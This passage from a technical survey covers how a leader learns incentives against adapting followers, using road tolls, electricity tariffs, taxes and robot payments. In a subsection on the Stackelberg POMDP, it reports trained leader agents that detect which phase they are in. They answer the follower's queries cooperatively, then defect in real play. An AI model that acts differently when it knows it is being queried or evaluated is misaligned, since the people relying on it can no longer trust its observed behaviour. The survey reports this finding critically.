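where d_r measures how strongly actions and states affect rewards, ρ is the strength of the bonus and γ is the discount. Their tariff experiment uses a discount of 0.9999, which makes the last factor 10,000. For the formula to guarantee convergence with that discount, ρ would have to be more than 10,000 times d_r, and a bonus that strong drowns out the immediate rewards. These constants describe the worst case, so learning may still converge in practice.

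### A Nash equilibrium under another name

He and colleagues call the fixed point a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium. Write V_L and V_F for the two players' long-run values. Their definition has two conditions:

- the follower's policy π_F maximises V_F(π_L, π_F), with π_L fixed;
- the leader's policy π_L maximises V_L(π_L, π_F), with π_F fixed.

These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader instead maximises V_L(π_L, BR(π_L)), where BR(π_L) is the follower's best response to π_L. The leader expects the follower to respond again whenever the leader changes its policy. If best responses are unique, a Stackelberg leader never does worse than at the Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its Nash policy and get the same response.

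The two-road example shows how much the leader can lose. Road A takes 1 hour, road B takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it, and a toll t on B leads to x = 1 − t. Suppose running the toll costs the leader the equivalent of 0.01 hours per driver for each unit of toll. A Stackelberg leader sets a toll of 0.495, and the average journey takes almost exactly 0.75 hours. The table shows what happens if the leader starts from a toll of 0.5 and takes turns with the drivers.

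| Turn | Toll | Share on B | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 hours |
| Leader | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 hours |
| Drivers | 0 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Leader | 0 | 1 | 1 hour |

On its first turn, the leader takes the traffic as given. The toll then seems to have no effect on travel times, so the leader drops it to save the running cost. The drivers respond by crowding onto B. On its next turn, the leader again sees no benefit from a toll and leaves it at zero. The process has converged, and the welfare gap is 0.25 hours per driver, as large as if the leader had never set a toll.

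The convergence condition holds here because the leader's best response is a toll of zero whatever the traffic, which makes d_L, and therefore the product, 0. The condition limits how strongly the players react to each other, but it doesn't require the leader to anticipate the followers' reactions.

A leader who wants revenue makes the opposite mistake. With half the drivers on B, it expects a higher toll to bring in more money, so it raises the toll to 1. The drivers all move to A and the leader collects nothing, although a toll of 0.5 would have collected 0.25 per driver. In the savings-tax game from the first section, taking turns also leads to the Nash equilibrium, which gives the government 2 instead of 3.

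Smoothing doesn't solve the problem. If tolling costs nothing, a leader who takes the traffic as given is indifferent between all tolls, and an entropy bonus makes it choose among them at random. If the available tolls are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and drivers respond to the average, the average toll is 0.5, which happens to be optimal. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the average is 0.2 and the welfare gap is 0.09 hours.

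*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) defines leader regret in a way that would reveal the mistake. It compares the leader's current policy with alternatives after the follower has responded to each, and contrasts this with a test that "artificially freezes the follower". At a toll of zero, the leader has no regret if the drivers' choices are frozen, but almost 0.25 hours of regret if the drivers can respond to each alternative toll.

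The existence theorem by He and colleagues proves only that a Nash equilibrium exists, so it doesn't help with the two-town game, which lacked a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium.

Transport researchers discovered the same problem decades earlier. A popular method for choosing road capacities alternated between optimising the roads for the current traffic and recalculating the traffic for the new roads. *Properties of the iterative optimization-equilibrium algorithm* shows that this method finds a Nash equilibrium, in which the planner and the road users compete on equal terms, instead of solving the planner's original problem.

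The Nash equilibrium can still be a useful prediction if the leader keeps readjusting. *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control*, published in 1993, treats alternating updates as a highly idealised model of traffic lights that adapt to drivers' routes from day to day. A traffic controller that resets its lights to suit yesterday's traffic has made no commitment, so the Nash equilibrium describes it better than the Stackelberg equilibrium does.

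### Can the follower see the leader's move?

The criticism would be weaker if the follower's policy could depend on the leader's current action. Suppose the drivers' policy is the rule x = 1 − t, which gives their split at every possible toll. A leader that holds this rule fixed can still predict the traffic at each toll, so it chooses the right toll. Jeong and Lee set up their game this way.

He and colleagues have the leader act first in each step, but they define each player's policy as a function of that player's own state only. Their formula for the value of an action includes the other player's action for both players, even though the follower hasn't moved yet when the leader chooses. The notation therefore doesn't show that the follower observes the leader's move before acting. A modeller could let the follower observe it by making the current toll part of the follower's state.

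Letting the follower see the current toll solves only part of the problem. If the follower looks ahead, its reaction to today's toll depends on the tolls it expects later, so a leader who treats that reaction as fixed also treats those expectations as fixed. Dynamic programming failed in the two-town game for the same reason.

Later versions of the work change the definition but not the learning process. In a shorter paper for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, He and colleagues write the leader's condition as

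π_L ∈ BR_L(BR_F(π_L)).

This condition still describes a Nash equilibrium, because BR_L means the leader's best policy against a fixed follower policy. It only resembles the "best response to the best response" that Bai and colleagues use to describe a Stackelberg choice. In their slides, He and colleagues do give the correct Stackelberg condition, in which the leader maximises V_L(π_L, BR_F(π_L)). But the slides' learning loop updates the leader against a fixed follower policy, so it doesn't generally solve that problem.

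*Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) studies players who repeatedly make small changes to their actions and observe the effect on their own costs. This kind of process can reach either equilibrium, depending on how fast the players learn relative to each other. If the follower adapts much faster than the leader, it has already responded by the time the leader judges a change, so the leader's updates take that response into account.

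### Many followers

He and colleagues extend the framework to a large crowd of identical followers with a mean-field approximation. One representative follower responds to the leader's policy and to the distribution of everyone's states and actions. This requires one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, the leader's policy stays fixed while the representative follower learns a best response to the current distribution, which it assumes will never change. The distribution then updates as if everyone had adopted that response, and the loop repeats until the response and the distribution both settle. In the outer loop, the leader learns its best policy against the settled behaviour and distribution, and the inner loop starts again. The leader now treats the whole crowd's behaviour as fixed when it learns, so the fixed point is still a Nash equilibrium.

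The inner loop needs its own convergence condition, as the two-road example shows. Suppose the toll is 0.5 and 40 per cent of drivers use B. B then costs 0.9 hours including the toll, so every driver's best response is to take it. Once they all do, it costs 1.5 hours and they all switch to A. B then costs only 0.5 hours, so they all switch back, and the loop never converges.

A softmax rule with α = 2 stops the cycle. If everyone starts on B, the share there goes from 1 to 0.27, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.53 as it approaches the even split. If α is above 4, the share keeps swinging. The smoothing also distorts the drivers' behaviour. Without a toll, the rule with α = 2 puts only about two thirds of drivers on B, whereas all of them would be there in the true equilibrium.

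The outer loop's condition in the original paper doesn't guarantee convergence, because it limits how strongly the crowd reacts to the leader but not how strongly the leader reacts to the crowd. If the crowd's reaction halves a difference between two policies and the leader's reaction then quadruples it, the difference doubles every round. He and colleagues correct the condition in the workshop paper by including the leader's sensitivity.

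### The electricity tariff experiment

He and colleagues test the mean-field version on a problem that electricity companies face as more homes install solar panels and batteries. Households with their own power buy less from the grid, so more of its fixed cost falls on everyone else. Richer households can more easily afford the equipment, so poorer ones pay a growing share.

The simulated grid has three nodes, joined by three transmission lines and supplied by four generators. Each node has 3,000 ordinary consumers with an income of $15,000, along with a group of "prosumers", who have solar panels and batteries and can both buy and sell power.

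| Node | Prosumers | Income | Battery capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $25,000 | 30 kWh |
| 2 | 500 | $45,000 | 60 kWh |
| 3 | 300 | $65,000 | 100 kWh |

The leader is a utility company that sets charges per kilowatt-hour, plus a fixed charge for each type of customer at each node. It aims to reduce inequality in the share of income that households spend on electricity. The followers are three aggregators, one per node, which decide when the prosumers' batteries charge and discharge. A system operator sets wholesale prices by finding the cheapest way to meet demand.

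The utility and the aggregators learn by proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method. Each simulated day has eight three-hour steps. The aggregators update at every step and the utility every three days. He and colleagues ran the simulation for 100 days and repeated it with five random seeds.

The utility learned to set higher fixed charges for groups with higher incomes. The gap between consumers and prosumers in the share of income spent on electricity fell from about 1 percentage point to about 0.7. For a household with an income of $15,000, 0.3 percentage points is $45 a year.

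This improvement is measured from the start of training to the end, and the aggregators were learning throughout, so some of it may come from their behaviour rather than the tariff. He and colleagues don't compare the learned tariff with a simple alternative, such as a fixed charge proportional to income.

Wholesale prices were also steadier, with an average change from one step to the next about 3 units lower than in a simulation without learning. But that simulation had no batteries either, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of storage. Even a simple rule that charged the batteries at midday and discharged them in the evening might have steadied prices.

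He and colleagues don't calculate a social optimum, so the experiment doesn't measure the welfare gap. They conclude that the learned policies achieve economic efficiency, but they report no measure of total cost or welfare.

A benchmark would be easy to calculate for the equality goal alone. A fixed charge doesn't depend on how much power a household uses, so the utility could set one for each group that makes every group's bill the same share of its income. Some poorer groups might need a negative charge, or rebate. If the rules allow rebates, the smallest attainable gap is zero, and the learned tariff's gap is 0.7 percentage points.

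Fixed charges probably also explain why the utility made progress despite the flaw in the learning process. Unlike a toll, a fixed charge changes the leader's objective directly, so the utility can learn that charging richer households more will reduce inequality even if it assumes that nobody will change their behaviour. The charges per kilowatt-hour are a harder test because they also affect when batteries charge and discharge. The aggregators can see the tariff and update 24 times as often as the utility, so the utility may have learned something about their reactions. To find out, one could change the final tariff slightly, let the aggregators learn again and check whether the utility does better.

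The simulation also leaves out the most important response to fixed charges, which is a household's decision whether to install panels or leave the grid. In the workshop paper, He and colleagues write that the learned policies encourage the adoption of renewable energy, but the simulation can't test this because the number of prosumers at each node never changes.

In *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management*, Cianchi, Rahimi Baghbadorani and colleagues (2026) design electricity tariffs without holding customers' behaviour fixed. The grid operator announces a tariff and a slightly different one, sees how much power customers would use under each, and adjusts the tariff according to which worked better for it. On the two roads, a leader using this method would find that the average journey takes 1 hour with no toll and 0.91 hours with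 a toll of 0.1, so it would raise the toll.

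## How can the leader's updates account for the followers' reaction?

A leader can learn whether to raise or lower a toll by trying two nearby tolls and comparing the results. If it knows enough about the drivers, it can calculate the direction instead. Either way, it is estimating the hypergradient, which is the derivative of its objective with respect to its policy, taking into account how the followers' response changes with that policy.

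### Deriving the hypergradient

Write f(t, y) for the leader's objective, where t is the rule and y is the followers' behaviour. If y(t) is their response to t, the chain rule gives

hypergradient = ∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂y × dy/dt.

The term ∂f/∂t is the direct effect of the rule, with behaviour held fixed. The rest is the effect through the followers' response. A leader who alternates updates with the followers uses only the direct effect.

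In the two-road example, the average journey takes x² + (1 − x) hours. The toll doesn't appear in this formula, so its direct effect is zero. Moving more drivers onto road B changes the average at the rate 2x − 1, and raising the toll changes x at the rate −1. The hypergradient is therefore −(2x − 1), which equals 2t − 1 because x = 1 − t. It is negative when t is below 0.5, so raising the toll shortens the average journey, and it is zero at the best toll, t = 0.5. If the leader starts with no toll and repeatedly subtracts a quarter of the hypergradient from it, the toll rises to 0.25, 0.375 and then 0.4375, halving its distance from 0.5 each time.

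This calculation used a formula for the response, which a leader seldom has. It may still know a condition that the response satisfies. Drivers stop switching roads when x + t − 1 = 0. If the toll changes slightly, x has to change so that the condition still holds, which means that dx/dt + 1 = 0 and therefore dx/dt = −1. The implicit function theorem justifies this step for smooth conditions in general. For a follower who maximises a payoff u(t, y), the condition is ∂u/∂y = 0, and the theorem gives

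dy/dt = −(∂²u/∂y²)⁻¹ × ∂²u/∂y∂t.

The last factor measures how strongly the rule shifts the follower's incentive. The inverse measures how far the follower must move before that incentive disappears. The flatter the follower's payoff is around its peak, the farther the follower moves.

A point where the hypergradient is zero is called a stationary point, and it need not be a good one. Any toll above 1 leaves road B empty, so a small change in the toll has no effect. A leader who starts with a toll of 1.2 therefore has a hypergradient of zero and keeps that toll, and the average journey remains 1 hour. Most guarantees for these methods are only for reaching a stationary point. Some are for reaching a local optimum, which is better than any nearby policy, but guaranteeing a global optimum usually requires further assumptions about the shape of the leader's objective.

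### The cost of second derivatives

If d numbers describe the follower's behaviour, ∂²u/∂y² is a d-by-d table called the Hessian, which the leader has to invert. For a neural network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, the Hessian has 100 million entries, and the leader would have to do about a trillion operations to invert it by a standard method at every update. The leader also needs the follower's payoff function. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) points out that Hessians estimated from simulated play can be very noisy.

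The formula also assumes that the follower has already reached its best response, and waiting for that before every update would be slow. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez et al., 2019) instead updates both players at once. The leader's steps become ever smaller relative to the follower's, so the follower stays close to its best response. The method's target is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. There, the follower's policy is better for it than any nearby alternative, and so is the leader's once the follower's response is taken into account. If the players start near enough to a stable equilibrium of this kind, they stay near it with high probability.

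The leader in this method still needs the Hessian to calculate how the follower will respond.

### Turning the response into a constraint

The leader can adjust both the rule and a proposed behaviour for the followers, with a penalty if a follower could get a higher payoff by behaving differently, as one way to avoid the Hessian. The penalty depends on the gap between the follower's best attainable payoff and its payoff from the proposed behaviour. Calculating how that gap changes requires only first derivatives.

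In the two-road example, a suitable penalty is a multiple of (x + t − 1)². Suppose the leader starts with no toll and everyone on B. Lowering x would reduce travel time, so the leader lowers the proposed x. Drivers wouldn't keep to that split without a toll, so the penalty rises, and the leader raises the toll to reduce it.

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* considers followers who play a game among themselves, and its method also uses only first derivatives. It assumes that the followers' payoffs are smooth and that their game is monotone, so the game has a single, stable equilibrium. The method reaches an approximately stationary point. However, the bound on the number of steps grows faster than 1/ε⁶ as the tolerance ε shrinks, so halving ε multiplies the bound by more than 64.

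*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wei, Han and Fu, drops the assumption that followers have a single best response and adopts the optimistic convention, in which they break ties in the leader's favour. Each follower has its own Markov decision problem (a Markov game with one player) and doesn't affect the others. The leader's reward depends on the followers' combined actions, and the leader can give each follower extra reward for particular actions in particular states.

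A payment changes a follower's value in proportion to how often the follower collects it, with later occasions discounted, so the constraint is easy to differentiate. If the follower would collect a payment more often under the proposed policy than under its own best policy, the payment is too small to support the proposal, and the algorithm raises it. The algorithm also changes the proposed policy to benefit the leader, while a multiplier keeps the policy close to optimal for the follower. Wei and colleagues prove that the process approaches a stationary point, although their bound includes an error that vanishes only if the step size shrinks too.

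A small example shows how much the choice of stationary point can matter. Two followers each have a preferred destination. The leader gets 5 if one of them goes elsewhere and 6 if both do. One follower will switch for a payment of 1 and the other for a payment of 2. The leader ends up with 4 if it pays only the cheaper follower, 3 if it pays only the other or both, and 0 if it pays nobody. All four options are stationary points. Paying nobody is one of them because a small payment costs the leader money without changing where either follower goes.

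The main experiment has two robots on a 6-by-6 grid. Each earns 10 at its preferred goal and 8 at either of two others, and loses 5 if it enters a fire. The leader gets 10 if both robots end up at the less preferred goals together, and less if only one does, minus a tenth of the payments it offers. Wei and colleagues started with payments of 2 to each robot and tried three starting policies.

| Starting policies | Final payments | Leader's reward | Reward minus cost |
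|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' best responses to the first payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Policies that maximise the leader's reward | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to cooperate, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The successful run started with the behaviour the leader wanted and found payments that would support it. When the algorithm started from the robots' actual responses, it cut payments that had little effect and ended with almost no payments. A leader can try many starting points and keep the best result, because the algorithm only simulates the robots. But the leader must know the robots' rewards and how they move, and Wei and colleagues leave the case of a leader with incomplete information to future work.

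### Estimating the response from behaviour

A leader that doesn't know the followers' payoffs can sometimes infer their reaction from what they do. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, assume that each follower gets an entropy bonus of strength λ for choosing unpredictably. Its best policy is then a softmax, and the derivative of a softmax has a simple form:

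change in π(a | s) = (1/λ) × π(a | s) × change in A(s, a).

In this formula, which contains no Hessian, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the follower's average choice.

For example, suppose a driver with λ = 0.5 is equally likely to take either road, and travel times are fixed. Raising the toll on B by 0.01 makes B worse by 0.01 and her average choice worse by 0.005. B's advantage over that average falls by 0.005, so the probability that she takes B falls by 2 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.005.

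The leader estimates the change in advantage by watching the follower act and adding up how a change in the rule would have altered the follower's later rewards. If the rule only adds payments or charges, the leader already knows these effects. If the rule also changes what happens next, as an income tax changes savings, the formula also requires the follower's long-run values. The follower can use any learning algorithm that gets close enough to its best response.

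Thoma and colleagues prove that this method converges to a stationary point. To halve the remaining hypergradient, the leader needs about 16 times as many updates, and the followers' responses must become more accurate too. The method allows many followers with different preferences, but only if they don't affect one another, so it doesn't cover drivers who slow each other down.

In one test, a follower walks through four rooms to one of two goals, and the leader imposes small penalties to steer it through a marked cell. Penalties reduce the leader's payoff, so imposing none is a local optimum. Thoma and colleagues compared their method with one that calculates the exact hypergradient from full knowledge of the follower's problem, and with one that only compares the leader's results under slightly different penalties. In one setting, their method scored 0.91 against 0.58 and 0.59, because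 the noise in its estimates helped it escape the local optimum. But it clearly won in only two of the nine settings, including this one, while the exact method did better in five, by 0.03 to 0.12.

They also tested taxes on two groups of simulated households with different tastes. The leader set an income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods, and social welfare rose by about 25 per cent during training. The method that only compared results reached the same welfare more slowly and set similar tax rates on all three goods, so taxing the goods differently seems to have mattered little for welfare in this model.

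A method that compares results is called zeroth-order because it uses no derivatives. Loftin and colleagues developed one for a leader that knows only its own payoff. The leader randomly shifts its policy up or down by a small amount δ and holds it there while the follower adapts. It then divides the resulting payoff by the shift to estimate the hypergradient.

A single estimate can be very inaccurate. On the two roads, a leader with a toll of 0.4 and a δ of 0.1 would find an average journey of 0.75 hours at a toll of 0.5 and 0.79 hours at 0.3, giving estimates of 7.5 and −7.9. Their average is −0.2, the correct hypergradient. Loftin and colleagues suggest subtracting a baseline before dividing. With the journey time of 0.76 hours at the current toll as the baseline, the estimates become −0.1 and −0.3, which have the same average but vary much less.

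The method also depends on giving the follower enough time to adapt. Suppose slow adaptation makes each measured journey time wrong by 0.005 hours. With a δ of 0.1, this changes the estimated slope by at most 0.05. With a δ of 0.01, the error can reach 0.5, which is larger than the slope itself. The leader therefore has to hold each trial for longer as it reduces δ. If the follower learns by gradient ascent and its payoff is curved sharply enough, the waiting time needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of trials.

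Loftin and colleagues assume that the follower has one smooth response to each leader policy. They prove that the leader then reaches a stationary point, and that this point is a local optimum if every stationary point is isolated and stable. *Follower Agnostic Methods for Stackelberg Games* (2023) also avoids the followers' Hessian and guarantees that the leader reaches a local optimum.

Loftin and colleagues tested their method on a market like the one Stackelberg studied, where two firms choose how much to produce. If both choose at once, each produces about 16.3 units and earns 267. The learning leader raised its output to the Stackelberg level of 24.5, and the follower cut its output to 12.25. At these outputs, the leader earns about 300 and the follower about 150, while buyers benefit from a lower price. The test was easy because the game has one equilibrium and the leader's waiting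 times were based on how fast the follower learned.

### Differentiating through a learning step

The methods so far look for the response that followers eventually settle on. Meta-gradient methods look at how a rule changes the followers' next learning step. Suppose a follower updates its policy by

θ′ = θ + β × gradient of the follower's payoff under the rule.

The rule affects the gradient and therefore θ′, and software can calculate its effect on θ′ exactly. The leader multiplies this by the effect of θ′ on social welfare and changes the rule accordingly, without having to invert a Hessian or wait for an equilibrium.

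*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests this idea in three simulated environments. After each learning step, the followers play again with their new policies, and the leader uses the result to judge its incentives. The leader needs access to the followers' policy parameters and gradients, which it would have in a simulation but not when the followers are people. Yang and colleagues suggest fitting models to the followers' observed behaviour instead.

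Their simplest environment is a room with a door. Anyone who leaves through it earns 10, but only if enough others pull a lever, which costs each of them 1. The leader can add up to 2 to anyone's reward. With five followers and two needed at the lever, the best attainable total is about 26. This counts 30 for the three who leave, minus 2 for pulling the lever and about 2 for the incentives. The leader reached this total, and also the optimum of about 40 with ten followers and five at the lever. (Both totals treat the incentives as a loss. If they count as transfers, like refunded tolls, the totals are 28 and 45.)

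For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a leader by ordinary reinforcement learning, much as Zheng and colleagues trained their tax planner. This leader succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. An incentive offered in one episode changes behaviour only in later episodes, after the followers have learned from it. The ordinary learner misses this effect because it credits each action only with the reward from the same episode. It also failed in a game where one player must clean up waste so that apples can grow for others to collect. In that game, the meta-gradient leader learned to reward one player for cleaning.

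The difference was smaller in a simulated economy with taxes, where workers earn money at any tax rate and the leader always gets some feedback. The meta-gradient leader still achieved a higher product of equality and productivity than the ordinary learner or US federal tax rates. Incomes were less equal than under the federal rates, but productivity was higher. Yang and colleagues ran each method only four times. When they started with workers already trained without taxes, one of the four meta-gradient runs later collapsed.

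A meta-gradient computed only one step ahead, as in these experiments, can underestimate the followers' reaction. Suppose drivers on the two roads move a tenth of the way to their equilibrium split each day, and running the toll takes 0.01 hours per driver for each unit of toll. The leader counts only a tenth of the eventual response, so it settles on a toll of 0.45 instead of 0.495. If drivers move only a hundredth of the way each day, it sets no toll at all, as would a leader that treats traffic as fixed.

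Something similar may have happened in one run of the tax experiment. Early in training, the leader taxed skilled workers heavily, which made incomes nearly equal and raised measured welfare. The workers then learned to work less, and productivity fell sharply. The leader later lowered many of these taxes, and productivity recovered.

### A network that predicts the equilibrium

Another way to obtain the derivative is to train a neural network that maps any game to its equilibrium. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) connects two networks. The first takes a description of a problem and proposes payments or taxes. The second, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts how the players will behave under them. The leader's loss depends on that prediction, and backpropagating the loss through the frozen network gives the derivative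 needed to improve the first network's proposals.

The method uses correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria, because a game can have several separate Nash equilibria and a small change in the payoffs can make one disappear. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator, much like a traffic light, draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their own part of it, and nobody gains by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. For either type, a mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so the network can predict the most random one, which is unique. The method also lets players pass up gains of up to 0.01, which makes the prediction change smoothly enough to have a derivative almost everywhere.

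Thoma, Piliouras and Marris trained one proposal network per task for two-player games with up to 16 actions each. In the contract task, an employer can't see what its two workers do, so it pays them according to the outcome. In the scheduling task, each player sends a job to one of several machines, and the leader uses taxes to make the last machine finish sooner. A typical job takes about 1 unit of time. The table gives the average improvement over no intervention, calculated first with the prediction network and then with an exact equilibrium solver. The last column adds a local search that starts from the proposal network's output.

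| Task and equilibrium | Predicted | Exact | Exact, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Scheduling, correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Much of the predicted gain disappears under the exact solver. In the worst case, 48 per cent of the contracts left the employer worse off than offering none, whereas the prediction network had put the figure at 21 per cent. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris think the proposal network may have learned to exploit errors in the predictions. They suggest continuing to train the prediction network on the games that the proposal network generates. A simpler safeguard would be to check each proposal with the exact solver and discard it if it does harm.

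The third task was to design a game whose equilibrium matches a given pattern of behaviour. A naive design, whose equilibrium makes all combinations of actions equally likely, had an average distance of 0.40 from the target. The network's designs were much closer, with exact distances of 0.18 and 0.07 for the two types of equilibrium. The predicted distances were smaller, at 0.06 and 0.04.

The main advantage of this approach is speed, since a trained network can propose incentives for a new problem without searching again. But the prediction network has to account for every combination of actions, so the method can handle only a few players. Larger populations need a different kind of approximation.

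### Followers who are still learning

Real followers may never finish adapting before the leader changes the rule again. Each change moves the equilibrium they are learning to play, and their trial and error adds noise. In *Finite-Time Convergence Rates in Stochastic Stackelberg Games with Smooth Algorithmic Agents*, Frankel, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) study how a leader should balance these two effects when it may not know the followers' goals. They separate the error that remains because the followers haven't finished optimising from the error caused by the moving equilibrium and the noise. They then design leaders that limit how fast the equilibrium moves relative to the noise, and bound how closely the players track it after a finite number of steps.

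The two roads show why speed matters. Suppose the leader raises the toll by 0.01 each day and drivers close a tenth of the gap to their new equilibrium each day. The share of drivers on B is soon about 0.1 above its equilibrium value. When the toll reaches 0.4, about 70 per cent of drivers are still on B instead of 60 per cent, and the average journey takes 0.79 hours instead of 0.76. A leader who judged the toll by that day's traffic would underestimate its benefit.

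Raising the toll by 0.001 a day would cut the lag to 0.01, but the leader would need 400 days instead of 40 to reach a toll of 0.4. If weather and chance shift the share on B by 0.05 from day to day, most of the extra days would be wasted.

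## How can the followers' learning be made part of the leader's training?

A leader that trains on simulated followers can wait until they have adapted to a rule before judging it. For example, it can hold a toll fixed until the simulated drivers have settled down, then score the toll only by what they do afterwards. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) builds a general training method on this idea, uniting earlier versions from 2022 and 2023. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem with a single decision-maker who sees only part of the current state. The method makes the followers' learning part of the leader's environment, so the leader can use ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no derivative of the followers' response.

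### Assuming a response rule

The designer first chooses a response rule, which maps each leader policy to the followers' behaviour. The rule can include chance, and the behaviour need not be an equilibrium. If B(π_L) is the distribution of the followers' policies π_F when the leader commits to π_L, the leader's problem is to

maximise the average of R_L(π_L, π_F) over all π_L, with π_F drawn from B(π_L),

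where R_L is the leader's total reward. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call a solution, together with the response to it, a behavioural Stackelberg equilibrium. It is an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium if the response rule always gives best responses.

The solution can be poor if the assumed learning rule is wrong. Suppose drivers in the two-road example all start on road B and close a tenth of the remaining gap to their equilibrium split each day, and the designer assumes that they stop adapting after ten days. By then they have closed about 65 per cent of the original gap, so a toll of t leaves a share of 1 − 0.65t on B. The best toll under this rule is 0.77, which splits the drivers evenly on day ten. If real drivers keep adapting, only 23 per cent end up on B, and the average journey takes 0.82 hours instead of the 0.75 that a toll of 0.5 would achieve.

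### Two phases in every episode

The algorithm that works out the followers' response may use the leader's policy only through queries. A query supplies everything the leader would have observed so far and returns the action the leader would take. Followers who learn by playing against the leader meet this requirement, because each step of play is a query. For example, a follower could try ten strategies for one game each and keep the one that earned the most reward.

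Each training episode then has two phases:

1. In the response phase, the followers start afresh and adapt to the leader's current policy by querying it. The leader receives no reward.
2. In the reward phase, the followers stop learning. The game starts again from the beginning, and the leader receives its normal rewards.

In a test by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, leaders did better in the final game when their training left out the rewards from the first phase, while the follower was still learning. The leader and the follower each choose A or B. If both choose A, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 0.001. If both choose B, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. A leader committed to A eventually gets 2, but the follower learns slowly because it has so little to gain. When only the final game counted, all 25 trained leaders got 2 in it.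 When rewards during the follower's learning also counted, only 5 of the 25 did, and the others got 1. In a version where the leader lost 5 for mismatched choices, none of them got 2.

Counting the earlier rewards makes sense if the leader cares about the transition, as a government might when the transition harms real people, but it changes the objective. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, note that Zheng and colleagues seem to reward their tax planner while the workers are still learning, in which case the guarantee for the two-phase approach would not cover their method.

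### Why the leader must not know which phase it is in

By the theorem, the best memoryless policy in the two-phase problem is also the leader's best commitment under the assumed response rule. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation. That observation contains the leader's whole history in the current game, so the leader can react to what followers did earlier in the game but can't remember the queries.

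The proof pairs each commitment in the original game with one memoryless policy in the two-phase problem, since both map game histories to actions. When the followers query this policy, they get the same answers as they would from the commitment, so their final behaviour has the distribution B(π_L). The reward phase is a fresh game between the same policy and that behaviour. Since the response phase adds no reward, each policy earns the same average reward in both problems, and the best policy in one is also the best in the other.

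The argument fails if the leader can tell the phases apart, because it can then answer queries with one policy and play another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed this in five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Leaders that couldn't see the phase averaged −0.8 per round. A leader can get −0.8 by defecting once and then copying the follower's previous move, which makes constant cooperation the follower's best reply. Leaders that could see the phase averaged 0. They answered the queries in a way that persuaded the follower to cooperate, then defected in every round of actual play.

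The deceptive leaders scored higher in training, but they had made no commitment, and real followers who saw the leader defect would stop cooperating. Deception can also arise by accident, because even a step counter in the leader's observations reveals the phase. Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that adding a step counter made learning fail.

The theorem covers the best policy but doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find it, so only the experimental results can show how well training works. All the main experiments use proximal policy optimisation, the policy-gradient method from the electricity study.

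### Crediting the answers to queries

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that policy gradient updates can point in the wrong direction if they are applied only to the leader's actions in the reward phase, and they give an example with a single query. A programmer might leave out the response phase to save time, because it brings no reward.

The leader chooses a and the follower chooses b, each either 0 or 1. The leader's reward is 2b − a, while the follower wants the two choices to match. The leader commits to choosing 1 with probability p. The follower queries this policy once, sees a random answer X, and plays b = X. The leader then draws a new choice A from the same policy, so its reward is 2X − A. Both X and A average p, so the leader's average reward is 2p − p = p. The leader should therefore raise p to 1.

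An update based only on the reward phase treats X as given. Choosing 1 then lowers the leader's reward by 1, so the estimated slope is −1 and the update lowers p. This leaves out the effect of p on the answer to the query, which adds 2 and makes the true slope 1. In a test that started from p = 0.5, the average reward after 1,000 updates was 0.989 with credit for the query and 0.011 without it. The leader trained without that credit made the same mistake as one who treats traffic as fixed when choosing a toll, even though its training simulated the follower's response.

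Suppose followers best-respond immediately, without any queries that the leader can learn from. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that in some games, neither a policy gradient nor tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run values, can then find the leader's best commitment. In the two-town game, if the threat of eviction from town 2 works, the firm stays in town 1, so the authority gets no experience of town 2 from which to learn that the threat is useful. A response phase can include queries about town 2 even if the firm never goes there.

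### Training the follower in advance

Simulating the followers' learning from scratch in every episode takes a lot of computation. If there is only one follower, the designer can instead train it once, before training the leader. The follower plays against many different leader policies. Before each game, it receives the leader's answers to a fixed list of queries, and it learns to choose its behaviour based on them. The designer then freezes the follower and trains the leader against it. The response phase then consists of only a few queries, and the theorem still applies, with the frozen follower's behaviour as the response rule.

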